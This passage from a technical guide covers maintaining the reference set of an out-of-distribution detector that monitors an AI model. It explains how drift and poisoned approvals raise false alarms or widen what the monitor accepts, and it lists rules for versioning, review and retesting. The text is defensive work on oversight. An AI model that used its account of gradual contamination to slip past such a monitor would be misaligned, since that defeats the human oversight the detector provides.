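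Normal use changes too, so refusing all updates isn't a good answer. Systems that watch computer networks for intruders face the same problem, and *METANOIA* (2025) uses regular small updates to reduce the false alarms that such changes cause. But developers can't safely make these updates from unlabelled data alone. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves that a harmless change in familiar cases and contamination by outliers can produce the same stream of unlabelled data, so no algorithm can tell the two apart from that stream, however long it is.

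In the same work, detectors calibrated on their training data produced 1.94 times the intended rate of false alarms, because the familiar cases had changed since that data was collected. With a target of 1%, a service with a million conversations would have about 9,400 more false alarms than intended.

Developers who recalibrate can also set the threshold too high. If they add approved alarms to the calibration set, they overrepresent high scores, because every one of those cases scored above the old threshold. Suppose the set has 999 cases and the threshold is the tenth-highest score. If developers add ten approved alarms, the threshold is still the tenth-highest of the 1,009 scores, but that score is now higher, so the detector will flag fewer bad cases. Developers should instead review a new random sample of recent cases and calibrate with the approved ones, including those that caused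 no alarm.

### Rules for maintaining the set

The following rules would limit these risks:

1. **Number every version.** Store the reference set with the exact model, SAE, detector and threshold that belong to it, and never edit an old version. Developers can then return to it if an update goes wrong.
2. **Record why each case is there.** The entry should state where the case came from, who approved it, what they checked and whether it first caused an alarm.
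3. **Review alarms twice.** An attacker can choose what to submit, so a second person should check every alarm before it enters the set. Developers should also limit how many similar cases they accept from one user or source.
4. **Collect updates in batches.** Automatic updating after each alarm leaves no time to notice that twenty approved cases are variants of one attack.
5. **Retest after every change.** This includes changes to the monitored model. Developers should refit the detector, set a new threshold on fresh cases, and measure recall separately for each known failure. They should also test harmful versions of whatever they have just approved, such as dangerous requests in Swahili.
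6. **Compare each version with the first.** The cases that the original detector flags and the current one accepts show how far the class has widened. Reviewers should check a random sample of them, because comparing each version only with the previous one can hide a long series of small steps. If the monitored model has changed, developers first have to refit the original reference set to the new model's activations.
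7. **Remove related cases together.** If an approved case turns out to be bad, developers should also review its closest neighbours and everything from the same source. They should then refit the detector from the remaining cases, since deleting an entry from a list doesn't undo its effect on a trained model.
8. **Recheck what the bad case let through.** The corrected detector should score all stored cases from the period when the bad one was in the set. Some of them may be failures that the earlier version accepted.
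9. **Retire old approvals.** When a product loses a function or a job ends, the developers should remove its examples. Otherwise the detector will continue to accept behaviour that nobody currently needs.
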